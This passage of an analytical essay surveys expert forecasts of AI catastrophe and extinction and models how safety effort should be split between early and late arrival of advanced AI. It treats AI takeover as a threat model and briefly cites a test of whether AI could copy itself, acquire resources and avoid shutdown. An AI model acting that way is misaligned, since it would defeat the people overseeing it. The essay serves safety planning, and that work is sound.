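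The forecasts also suggest that experts think AI would be safer if it arrived later. If the conditional risk were 10% regardless of when AI arrives, a 2% risk in the slow scenario would imply only a 20% chance that it arrives by 2100. But the Forecasting Research Institute reported that in the previous wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists by 2100. The comparison is rough, because the 80% covers all scenarios and AI that arrives late has fewer years before 2100 in which to cause harm. Still, in their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt.

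The weight the rapid scenario deserves depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that the average economist gave a similar scenario a 14% chance. Using that estimate and treating all slower progress as the slow scenario, the risk of catastrophe by 2050 is about 1.6%. A 50% chance of rapid progress would raise the risk to 3%. METR's findings at Anthropic came after both surveys and are a reason to move towards the higher figure, although they provide little evidence about robots, which the rapid scenario includes.

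Some of the serious harms on the panel's list would not kill anyone directly. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, up from two now. When the forecast doesn't assume rapid progress, the median expert expects the number to stay about the same.

### How the definition changes the answer

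In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Hadshar reports the median forecasts for AI causing the death of more than 10% of people within five years, and for AI causing extinction, which included a fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Forecasters in 2022 | Harm from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Over 10% die | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
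| AI experts | Over 10% die | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' 2050 estimate for mass death is between four and five times their estimate for extinction, and the superforecasters' is 24 times theirs. Many forecasters doubted that AI could reach, or would try to reach, the millions of people in very remote places.

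The same superforecasters put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity at 0.5% by 2030 and 1.83% by 2050. That is a 3.7-fold rise, roughly in proportion to the number of years, as we would expect from a state risk. Their estimate for AI was 73 times higher for 2050 than for 2030. They thought AI was very unlikely to be dangerous enough to kill that many people by 2030, so nearly all the risk they saw came from AI developed later.

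At the other extreme, a loose definition of catastrophe can make one seem close. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to assess 24 kinds of AI risk for 2025 to 2030, as Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Examples of such outcomes in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* include more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. According to MIT Sloan, the estimates also assume that governments and companies continue on their current paths.

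These numbers are hard to reconcile with the LEAP forecasts. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. LEAP's median expert implied only about a 16% chance by 2031 of an event defined by the same financial threshold and a far lower death toll. The risks in the MIT study surely overlap, so the combined chance is below 85%, and intangible harms may account for many of the high ratings. The study's 10% figure should not go into the formula as the conditional risk of mass death.

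### Surveys about extinction

The most-quoted survey figure comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

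The survey question had no deadline, so the 5% is neither a 10-year nor a 20-year risk. A researcher who expected disaster in 2300 could have answered 50% while seeing no danger before 2046. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% when the survey limited the period to 100 years, but that period is still five times as long as the 20-year horizon. Disempowerment is also broader than extinction, because people could permanently lose control and survive.

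Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the survey after reading its questions. He objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions assumed an existential threat. The survey invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 answered. If other skeptics also refused, the results would overstate the field's concern.

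Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard University audience that answered an adapted version of the question before hearing the speakers. Their median was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. The gap may partly reflect that the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and that AI had improved a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

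Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement adds almost no evidence about the risk, since the models probably learned from published surveys and other people's opinions, as Kauk acknowledges.

### Do people disagree about dates or about danger?

If two people disagree about the risk only because they expect AI at different times, they should agree once they assume the same date. After the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070 and to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. Without that assumption, their median estimates for extinction caused by AI had been 0.225% and 2%. Assuming AGI by 2070 reduced the gap between the groups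 only from about ninefold to sixfold.

The test is imperfect because "by 2070" still allows one person to imagine AGI in 2035 and another in 2065, and because the later question covered extinction from any cause.

Rosenberg and colleagues examined the reasons in more depth. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. Participants read each other's arguments, held video calls and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The study defined existential catastrophe strictly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

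Both groups expected powerful AI, which they defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields, to arrive by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. Dividing each group's risk estimate by its chance of arrival gives the risk if powerful AI does arrive, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. For this definition and deadline, the gap between the groups' overall risk estimates comes entirely from how dangerous they think powerful AI would be.

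The researchers asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. This 405-year gap reflects views about danger as well as timing, since someone who expects people to keep AI under control will give a late date even if they expect very capable AI soon. Sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks to need humans, and thought AI would need much better robots to gain power over the physical world. They put the chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely at 20.4%, compared with the worried group's 4%.

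Timing explains more of the two groups' disagreement about less extreme harms. Both groups estimated the chance of at least one outcome from a list that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| Period | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

Over the whole thousand years, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The groups broadly agreed that AI could go badly wrong and differed mainly about when. They still disagreed widely about extinction. The worried group gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.02%.

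Sceptics thought slower progress would reduce the danger. The median sceptic would have halved their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 if investment in AI fell by 2030 to a quarter of its 2021 level. That change is small compared with the more than hundredfold difference between the groups' estimates.

Karger and colleagues found a similar pattern in economics. Economists' forecasts for growth and employment differed mostly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

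The 2023 study is small, and its organisers chose people who already disagreed strongly, so its gap is wider than that between two typical experts. It also predates most of the progress that has shortened timelines. Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their views closer together. The best one they found was whether independent testers would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair.

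Several sceptics nevertheless found their own estimates alarming. One called a 1% risk high, and another thought governments should respond the same way whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

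## How should effort be divided between an early and a late arrival?

Anyone who thinks advanced AI is about as likely to arrive by 2036 as in the ten years after that should put most of today's effort into the early case. Work done after 2036 can still help with a late arrival, but it would come too late for an early one. The main exception is work that takes many years to mature, such as building a research field. Even that work loses much of its value if AI is likely to arrive within a few years.

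### What to do first and what to leave until later

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a post for the Global Priorities Project, asked when an hour of work against a threat to humanity does the most good. One reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing what would help against a danger that is still far away. After ten years of work on making self-improving AI safe, someone might learn that the main danger lay elsewhere, that regulation would have achieved more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 might well have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

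Four other factors favour starting early:

- Course-setting means working out which direction to take. A field that is training the wrong specialists loses less if it finds out in year 2 than in year 12.
- Self-improvement means gaining lasting skills or influence. A degree at 22 leaves more years in which to use it than a degree at 50.
- Growth means using work now to get more work later. Ord guessed that an hour spent building a movement could yield a hundred hours in the future.
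- Serial depth is the number of steps that have to follow one another. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are.

Ord was least sure about serial depth, because examples from business suggested that such work needed a head start of at most a couple of years. Overall, Ord advised spending the next decade mainly on the first three and leaving most research on specific dangers until later, except for early research that would show whether a danger was real or make the subject respectable enough to attract academics.

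That advice depended on the forecasts of the time. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and Ord put most of the risk from AI 25 to 35 years away. Ord's decade for growth ended in 2024, so by that timetable the emphasis should already have moved towards specific research.

A shorter wait also leaves less time for growth. A movement that grows by 20% a year is 38 times as large after 20 years, six times as large after ten, and only 1.7 times as large after three. Money that earns 3% a year above inflation gains 81% in 20 years but 34% in ten. Ord expected movements to grow more slowly once they had reached the people easiest to interest, and warned that very rapid growth could change a movement's values or make it collapse.

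### Why extra work is worth less on a crowded problem

To compare early and late scenarios with numbers, we need to know how much an extra year of work improves the chance of success. That depends on how hard AI safety is, which nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* shows how to reason under that uncertainty.

Suppose a problem will take somewhere between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years to solve, and each tenfold range in between (10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on) is equally likely to contain the answer. There are four such ranges, so each has a 25% chance. If *x* is the least work that might be enough and *y* is the most that might be needed, the chance of having solved the problem after *z* researcher-years is:

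chance of success = ln(*z*/*x*) ÷ ln(*y*/*x*)

The chance is 25% after 100 researcher-years and 50% after 1,000. Each doubling of the total adds 7.5 percentage points, but doubling from 100 takes 100 more researcher-years, while doubling from 1,000 takes 1,000 more. One more researcher-year therefore does ten times as much good when the total is 100 as when it is 1,000. In general, the benefit of an extra unit of work is proportional to 1/*z*, where *z* is the total effort.

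This is a reasonable starting point for a research question that nobody knows how to answer. It fails when people know something about the size of the job. A programme to vaccinate billions of people clearly needs billions of dollars, so its second million would achieve almost nothing. The formula also assumes that a solution exists. If there is only a 60% chance that it does, work on the problem is worth 60% of the calculated amount.

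### Two models that disagree

Cotton-Barratt used this rule in 2015 to compare work for AI that arrived within 20 years with work for AI that arrived in the 50 years after that. Work is worth more if the scenario is likely, if today's research will still be relevant when AI arrives, and if few other people will have worked on the problem by then. His first model multiplies the three:

value of early work ÷ value of late work = (*p*ₑ/*p*ₗ) × (*n*ₑ/*n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ/*r*ₑ)

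Here *p* is the probability of each scenario, *n* is the relevance of work done now, and *r* is the total effort people will have made before they need a solution. The subscripts *e* and *l* stand for early and late. The effort ratio is inverted compared with the others because an extra unit of effort is worth one divided by the total.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Eight of them estimated the first ratio after a discussion. The other ratios received five estimates each, made without discussion.

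| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of early arrival ÷ late arrival | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work if AI is early ÷ late | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total effort if AI is late ÷ early | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Past effort on the late problem ÷ the early problem | 3 | 1–10 |

With the median values, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but an extra unit of work on it was worth about three times as much, mainly because the late problem would eventually receive ten times as much effort.

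The first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. The second assumes the opposite. Each problem attracts new work in proportion to the work already done on it, so anyone who raises the total by 1% today leaves it 1% higher for good. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is 100 or 1,000. The long wait therefore no longer counts against late work. What matters is how cheaply we can add 1% now, and that is cheaper for the problem with less past work:

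value of early work ÷ value of late work = (*p*ₑ/*p*ₗ) × (*h*ₗ/*h*ₑ)

Here *h* is the work done so far. Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes late work about one and a half times as valuable as early work.

The reversal depends on whether work done today attracts more work later. Suppose people have done 100 units of work on a problem and the total will grow to 1,000. One extra unit today raises the final total to 1,001 in the first model and to 1,010 in the second, where it attracts further work. Writing a technical paper that few people read is closer to the first case, and persuading a talented student to join the field is closer to the second. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models and concluded that work aimed at late scenarios should mainly try to attract more people.

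The inputs are guesses by a few colleagues, and they differ enormously. The first model gives 0.12 if we combine the answers least favourable to early work, and 153 if we combine the most favourable. The second model ranges from 0.17 to 17. Perhaps no single researcher held such extreme views on every ratio, but Cotton-Barratt found that replacing one person's estimates with another's could turn a clear preference for early work into a clear preference for late work. His firmest conclusion was that the two kinds of work were of similar value, so an unusually good opportunity in either would often beat a typical one in the other.

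The result also depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If the benefit of an extra unit of effort instead falls with the square root of the total, ten times the effort makes an extra unit only 3.2 times less valuable. The first model then gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2, or about 1, and the preference for early work disappears.

### The same models with today's forecasts

In 2015 the low probability of early scenarios counted against prioritizing them, but many forecasters no longer think it is low. Forecaster A from the previous section gives AI a 60% chance of arriving in the first decade and 15% in the second, a probability ratio of 4. Forecaster B gives 20% and 25%, a ratio of 0.8. Even B's ratio is nearly four times the 2015 median, although B's periods are shorter than those used in 2015.

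The other inputs need new values because the two periods are now neighbouring decades, and the ones here are illustrative. The second decade is closer than Cotton-Barratt's late period was, so today's work is only 1.25 times as relevant to the early case as to the late one. If people do three times as much safety work in the second decade as in the first, the late case gets four times the total effort of the early case. Much recent research is about existing models, so suppose past work on the late problem is half the past work on the early one.

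| Inputs | Probability ratio | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 medians | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Forecaster A | 4 | 20 | 2 |
| Forecaster B | 0.8 | 4 | 0.4 |

A should prefer early work in both models. B, like the researchers of 2015, should prefer early work if it stands alone and late work if it draws in other people. B should therefore care less about the exact year of arrival than about whether a project will recruit anyone.

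The second model depends heavily on its assumption about past work. Cotton-Barratt suspected that people would avoid the early problem because they hate to look silly. Someone who rightly gave early AI a 1% chance and spent 20 years preparing would, 99 times out of 100, seem to have wasted those years. In the Forethought essay, however, Ord writes that governments and universities still do too little for early arrival, but that the professionals who work on AI risk already prepare heavily for it and may even be betting on it. If he is right, a government official and a safety researcher with the same timeline should shift their efforts differently, the official toward early arrival and the researcher toward late arrival.

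In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests a simpler rule: act as if AI will arrive at the 30th percentile of one's timeline, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 30%. If arrival is equally likely in each year within a decade, that date is the end of 2031 for A and the end of 2040 for B. Delaney lists reasons for planning for early arrival and for late arrival, and finds those for early arrival slightly stronger. One is that switching from an early plan to a late one is easier than the reverse.

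The rule is handy, but it suits A better than B. If B planned only for 2040, B would have no plan for the 20% chance of arrival by 2036. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and says that, in theory, people should weigh the effects of their actions across all possible dates.

### Dividing the next ten years

The two models estimate the value of one extra unit of work, but not how a whole community should divide its time. In an example of that problem, 500 people work on AI safety until AI arrives, which is equally likely to happen at the end of 2036 or the end of 2046.

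Splitting the first decade's work evenly between the two cases gives each 2,500 person-years. If AI has not arrived by the end of 2036, all 500 people can spend the second decade on the late case, which brings its total to 7,500. An even split today therefore gives the late case three times as much work as the early one, even though it is no more likely. Both cases get 5,000 person-years only if everyone spends the entire first decade on the early one.

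With logarithmic returns, equal totals are also the best outcome. The last unit of work on each case should be worth the same, otherwise moving some work across would help. If *p* is the chance of early arrival, *E* the total work on the early case and *L* the total on the late one, then:

*p*/*E* = (1 − *p*)/*L*

The total effort on each case should therefore be proportional to its probability. Two decades of work are available, but work on the early case must be done in the first, so that case should get a share of the first decade's work equal to twice its probability, up to 100%. A 10% chance of early arrival justifies 20% of the first decade's work, and a 25% chance justifies half.

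B gives early arrival a 20% chance and late arrival 25%, which leaves a 55% chance that AI arrives after 2046 or never. If we ignore that 55%, as Cotton-Barratt ignored arrival after his late period, early arrival accounts for 20 of the other 45 percentage points, or 44%. B should then spend 89% of the first decade's work on early arrival, despite thinking late arrival more likely. If we instead count the 55% as arrival in 2056, the figure falls to 60%, because more of the first decade's work should go towards the two later dates. Either way, early arrival should get a much larger share of that work than its 20% probability.

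The example undervalues long projects. It treats a year of late-case work in 2037 as a perfect substitute for a year in 2027, which is wrong for projects with many steps that must be done in order. It also fixes the workforce at 500, although ten people who spent the next decade recruiting and training might add hundreds to the workforce of 2037. And much of the work would help in both cases. For example, a better way to detect lying by an AI could be useful in 2030 and in 2045. The 89% is best read as the share for work that helps only if AI comes early, assuming nothing done now can increase the effort available later.

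### What if a little work achieves nothing?

With logarithmic returns, the first units of work are the most valuable, so neglected scenarios always look attractive. But if safety needed ten connected advances and an early arrival left time for only two, extra work on the early case might achieve almost nothing.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) allows for this possibility. It models a single funder who spends money on safety research and on influence over AI developers, and saves the rest. As the world becomes better prepared, the chance of success rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A computer search found the spending schedule with the highest overall chance of success.

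Their best guesses were that funders of AI safety should spend 5–35% of the available money each year, when those funders were spending at most 3%. The rate was highest when the median arrival date was 2030 and the safety problem was hard. If the problem was just as hard but the median was 2040 or later, the rate fell below 10%.

Cook and Corlouer also tested whether funders who think AI will probably come soon, but that they can't do anabout it, should save their money for the worlds where it comes late. In their model, this was only occasionally the best strategy. It required a very low chance of success at first, a steep improvement that funders could reach within a few decades, and little risk that other disasters would make the savings useless. Influence over developers also had to be unimportant, or at least not become much more expensive.

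The best plan also depended on the size of the budget. With ten times the budget, the model's funder spent much faster to reach the steep part of the curve at once, while with a tenth of the budget it did best by saving up to get there. The second plan doesn't apply to a small donor who gives alongside many others, because the model's single funder controls all the money.

These results are sensitive to how the model is built. An earlier model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gave a best spending rate of no more than 5% a year, even if AI arrives very early. Cook and Corlouer also found, to their surprise, that funders should spend faster if research is highly serial, and they left the explanation for later work. They admit that their model doesn't handle research outside the funder's control well, which matters most if AI comes late. In both models,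 the best spending rate is higher when arrival is closer, but neither gives a reliable figure for how much higher.

### Projects that take years to pay off

An individual choosing between projects can use a quicker test. If a project takes *L* years to have its effect, it keeps roughly this fraction of its value:

fraction kept = chance that AI arrives more than *L* years from now

Ord applied this lead-time rule to writing books. After *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity, he decided that there was no time to write another, but he later came to see that reason as weaker. He gave transformative AI only about a 20% chance of arriving within the five years that a book needs, so a new book would keep about 80% of its value. It would be worth writing if it was at least 1.25 times as good as the best project with immediate results.

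The table applies the rule to A, B and a third forecaster, C, who expects AI to arrive in 2027. C's invented numbers are a 60% chance of arrival in 2027 and a 90% chance by the end of 2031. The 60% figure is near the top of the 35–65% range that Lifland and colleagues gave for the chance that AI beats top experts before 2028. The last column is based on the assumption that work does three times as much good if AI arrives within five years, because fewer people will have had time to help.

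| Forecaster | Arrival within 5 years | Value the book keeps | Value kept with triple leverage for early arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10% | 90% | 75% |
| Ord | 20% | 80% | 57% |
| A | 30% | 70% | 44% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 4% |

Ord's entry in the last column comes from giving the 20% triple weight. A project that helped immediately would score 20 × 3 + 80 = 140, while the book would score 80, or 57% as much.

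Suppose each forecaster could instead do something that helps immediately but is half as good as the book. By the simple rule, A should write the book, since 70% is more than 50%. With triple leverage, A should choose the quicker project. Ord and B should write the book in both cases, and C should choose the quicker project in both. Only A's choice therefore depends on the leverage of early work.

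Ord agrees that neglect of early scenarios is a separate reason for urgent work, and sometimes a bigger one than the chance of finishing too late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) likewise separates the probability of a date from how much an effort would achieve if AI arrived then. Ord still guesses that in about half of cases, someone whose best option takes five to ten years would be right to stick with it, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best. That reasoning doesn't justify C's book, which would have to be ten times better than the alternative even without the extra leverage.

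C could be wrong. Mowshowitz rejects any plan that relies on the crucial events coming after 2027, and any plan that fails with no fallback if they do come after 2027.

### Where the lead-time rule goes wrong

The rule counts no benefit from a project until it is finished, but most projects produce some benefit earlier. A doctoral student may publish useful papers in the second year, and a new research organisation can advise governments long before it is well known. If half of a project's benefit came after one year and half after five, C would keep 40% of the first half and 10% of the second, or 25% of the total instead of 10%.

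Unfinished research might also be useful to AI. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand a half-developed theory to AI systems, which would finish it much faster than humans could. Without such a theory, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. This approach could work for the mathematical theory of how agents make decisions, which might take humans decades to make practical.

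If *s* is the fraction of a project's value that survives when AI arrives before it is finished, the rule becomes:

fraction kept = chance of later arrival + *s* × chance of earlier arrival

One reader thought that short timelines would still cut the usefulness of long research to about a tenth. With *s* at 0.1, C keeps 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 19%. With *s* at 0.5, it would keep 55%, so the result depends heavily on how well the handover works. Readers pointed out that the AI might be untrustworthy, the half-finished theory might point in the wrong direction, or a company that controlled the best models and most of the computing power might not care about the idea. A researcher who counts on a handover should therefore write down for the successor what remains to be done and how to check whether an answer is right.

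The lead-time rule also assumes that nothing done after AI arrives matters. *Timelines to what?* proposes counting down to the most important decisions about AI instead, some of which may come years after a technical milestone. In its example, Ryan Greenblatt's estimates imply an even chance that AI will fully automate AI research by March 2031, but they place only 15% of the importance of all decisions before 2029, with 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after 2036.

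The essay applies these weights to someone considering a two-year master's degree starting in January 2027. The degree would make the person 40% more effective in each year from 2029 to 2036 and make no difference after that. If we simply assume that AI arrives at the end of 2033 and that nothing afterwards counts, the two options tie, because seven years of work without the degree equals five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness.

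The degree comes out slightly ahead under Greenblatt's weights. Without it, the person is already working when decisions with a combined weight of 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 are made before the end of 2036. With it, the person misses the first 15 but gets 1.4 × 45 = 63. The degree falls behind if work before 2029 does three times as much good as work in 2029–2036, and work after 2036 does a third as much. After rescaling so that the weights again add up to 100, the totals are then 87 without the degree and 61 with it.

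The threefold advantage is a rough number adapted from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and it could be quite wrong, according to the essay. The two choices would be equal at an advantage of 1.2, so a small increase in the value of work before 2029 is enough to reverse the decision.

Sometimes the deadline for useful research comes before advanced AI arrives. A government might sign a ten-year contract that gives one company control of its military AI, or two rivals might commit themselves to a race that neither can leave. A report meant to inform either choice would be too late if it appeared two years afterward, even if advanced AI was still five years away.

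## Who should prepare for an early arrival, and who for a late one?

Experienced people who can start useful work now should mostly prepare for AI to take over AI research within a few years. Students, large funders and people who want to improve the world after advanced AI arrives have more reason to prepare for later dates. These groups differ in how much they could achieve by each date, so two people with the same timeline can reasonably make different plans.

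### Two ways to improve the future

In a Forethought note from January 2026, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill compare three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The first two dates fall within the 10-year horizon and the third within the 20-year horizon. They compare only how much leverage work has in each scenario, not how likely each scenario is.

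In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies would probably develop advanced AI first, and few governments or industries outside software would have adopted much AI. By 2035, China might be ahead, and AI like today's would have had years to spread through the economy. By 2045, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead. Taylor and MacAskill expect takeoff to be slower if it starts later, which would give institutions more time to react.

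They call lowering the risk of AI takeover "takeover impact", and making the future better if there is no takeover "trajectory impact". Each is a product of two terms:

takeover impact = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = increase in the value of the future without a takeover × chance of avoiding a takeover

The second term matters because preventing an AI takeover achieves much less if a dictator then rules the world permanently, and a plan for sharing power fairly achieves nothing if AI takes over first.

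On a scale from 0, for a future after AI takeover, to 1, for the best achievable future, Taylor's 2035 estimate for a future without takeover is 0.27 and MacAskill's is 0.068. Assume the chance of avoiding takeover is 80%. Cutting the takeover risk by one percentage point then adds 0.01 × 0.27 = 0.0027 under Taylor's estimate and about 0.0007 under MacAskill's. Raising the value of a future without takeover by 0.01 adds 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 under either estimate. MacAskill therefore has more reason to work on the quality of the future, unless improving it is much harder than preventing a takeover.

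### What is the future worth at each date?

Taylor and MacAskill estimate the value of a future without AI takeover by multiplying four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps went well. The first is the chance that the world avoids extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. The second is that it avoids other catastrophes, such as wars and engineered pandemics. The third is that people with good enough values hold some of the power. The fourth is that these people avoid mistakes such as fixing their values too early, suppressing important ideas or failing to make deals with people who want something different.

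| Chance of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values having power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or cooperation | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
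| **Product** | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

The published product for Taylor's 2045 scenario is 0.14, but the four factors multiply to 0.157. Correcting this lowers the ratio of 2035's value to 2045's from 1.93 to about 1.75. Without rounding, MacAskill's ratio rises slightly, from 1.58 to 1.62. 2035 still has the highest value in both sets of estimates.

Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 points in the 2027 scenario by Taylor's estimate, or by about 1.6 points by MacAskill's. The published ratios of 2035 to 2027 are 1.29 for Taylor and 1.54 for MacAskill, or 1.31 and 1.56 without rounding.

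### Which guesses matter most?

Taylor and MacAskill think the main problem with a late arrival is the greater influence of authoritarian governments such as China's, and the main problem with a very early one is extreme concentration of power. But the factor for extreme concentration has little direct effect on the result. If we hold the chances for values and for reflection constant across the three dates, most of the advantage of 2035 disappears.

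| Advantage of 2035 | Taylor, all factors | Taylor, values and reflection constant | MacAskill, all factors | MacAskill, values and reflection constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 2027 | 31% | 4% | 56% | 6% |
| Over 2045 | 75% | 8% | 62% | 10% |

Most of the result therefore comes from guesses about who will hold power and how well they will reflect. Taylor calls the numbers for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was particularly unsure about reflection. Concentrated power also affects these guesses. For example, a world run by 100 people would not count as extreme concentration but would be less likely to include rulers with good values.

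We can test the assumptions about China more directly. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining the power to dominate all its rivals in the 2027 scenario, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045, and thinks such dominance would lead to extreme concentration of power half the time. If the United States were dominant instead, Taylor puts the risk of a coup at 22%, 10% and 7% at the three dates. If a dominant China were no more dangerous than a dominant United States, the future would be worth about 0.22 in the 2027 scenario, 0.31 in 2035 and 0.20 in 2045, so 2035 would still be clearly the best.

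If we also give 2045 the same chances for values and reflection as 2035, the 2045 scenario moves slightly ahead, at 0.319 against 0.314. Anyone who doubts that Chinese leadership would be worse on all these counts therefore has reason to doubt the case against a late arrival. MacAskill also mentions an argument, suggested by Taylor, that a state with tight control over information might protect people better from harmful ideas spread by AI.

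Taylor and MacAskill acknowledge that their estimate is fragile. They initially expected later arrival to be better because a very early one seemed so chaotic. Afterwards, they thought that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 the best date. Their agreement on 2035 is also weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because they discussed the arguments and wrote the note together. They consider the method more important than the numbers.

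### What follows for each role

Taylor and MacAskill favour preparing for the early scenario if you are an experienced researcher or policymaker who can start at once. If AI research becomes automated soon, there will be plenty of money but few people ready to use it, so an extra capable person could make an unusually large difference. They find it plausible, though they have no measurements to confirm it, that such people could reduce takeover risk by at least 30–50% more in the 2027 scenario than in the 2035 one, which is roughly the difference their estimates require to favour the early scenario.

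Funders who want to prevent AI takeover are advised to focus on scenarios in which advanced AI arrives closer to 2035. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, because new organisations have to hire and train staff. A slower takeoff might also give funders more time to pay for research by AI systems that people can still control.

Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend that people working on the quality of the future prepare for the 2045 scenario, mainly because they expect takeover to be less likely if AI arrives later. As an example with invented numbers, if the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% in 2027 and 85% in 2045, the same improvement in the future would be worth 42% more in the later scenario. But that improvement may be harder to achieve, because safety researchers now have close ties to the leading AI companies and would probably lose much of that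 influence if governments or Chinese companies took the lead.

The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, would also have more time to grow if advanced AI arrived later. Taylor and MacAskill put its past growth at 10–25% a year. Governments and other funders would probably be doing more by then, which would leave less for the community to add.

One commenter on Forethought's essay about broad timelines objected to putting so much effort into improving the future, and doubted that such work has more leverage if AI arrives late. The commenter also expected work aimed at an early arrival to be more useful if AI came late than work aimed at a late arrival would be if AI came early.

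Since January, the evidence has shifted towards early arrival. For someone who, after METR's findings at Anthropic, now thinks 2027 is three times as likely as a date around 2035, a 1.3-fold or 1.6-fold difference in leverage is small by comparison. But 2027 is also much closer than it was when Taylor and MacAskill wrote. A researcher who starts in January 2027 and needs six months to become useful would have only six months left that year.

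### Students

A student has more to gain from waiting than an established researcher does, because students' abilities and influence are growing faster. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd estimated that someone who has spent ten years rising through government might have 10 or even 100 times the influence of a new graduate. He therefore advises most young people to prepare for a somewhat later arrival than the most urgent scenario, while established people can concentrate on the urgent one.

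Under the lead-time rule, the value of waiting depends heavily on the forecast. Suppose ten years of experience would make a student ten times as effective. A year of work in 2037 would then be worth 8 times as much as a year now to forecaster B from the previous section, who gives an 80% chance that AI arrives after 2036. It would be worth 4 times as much to A, who gives a 40% chance, and no more than a year now to C, who gives at most a 10% chance. If work done now had triple leverage, the later year would be worth only a third more than a year now to A.

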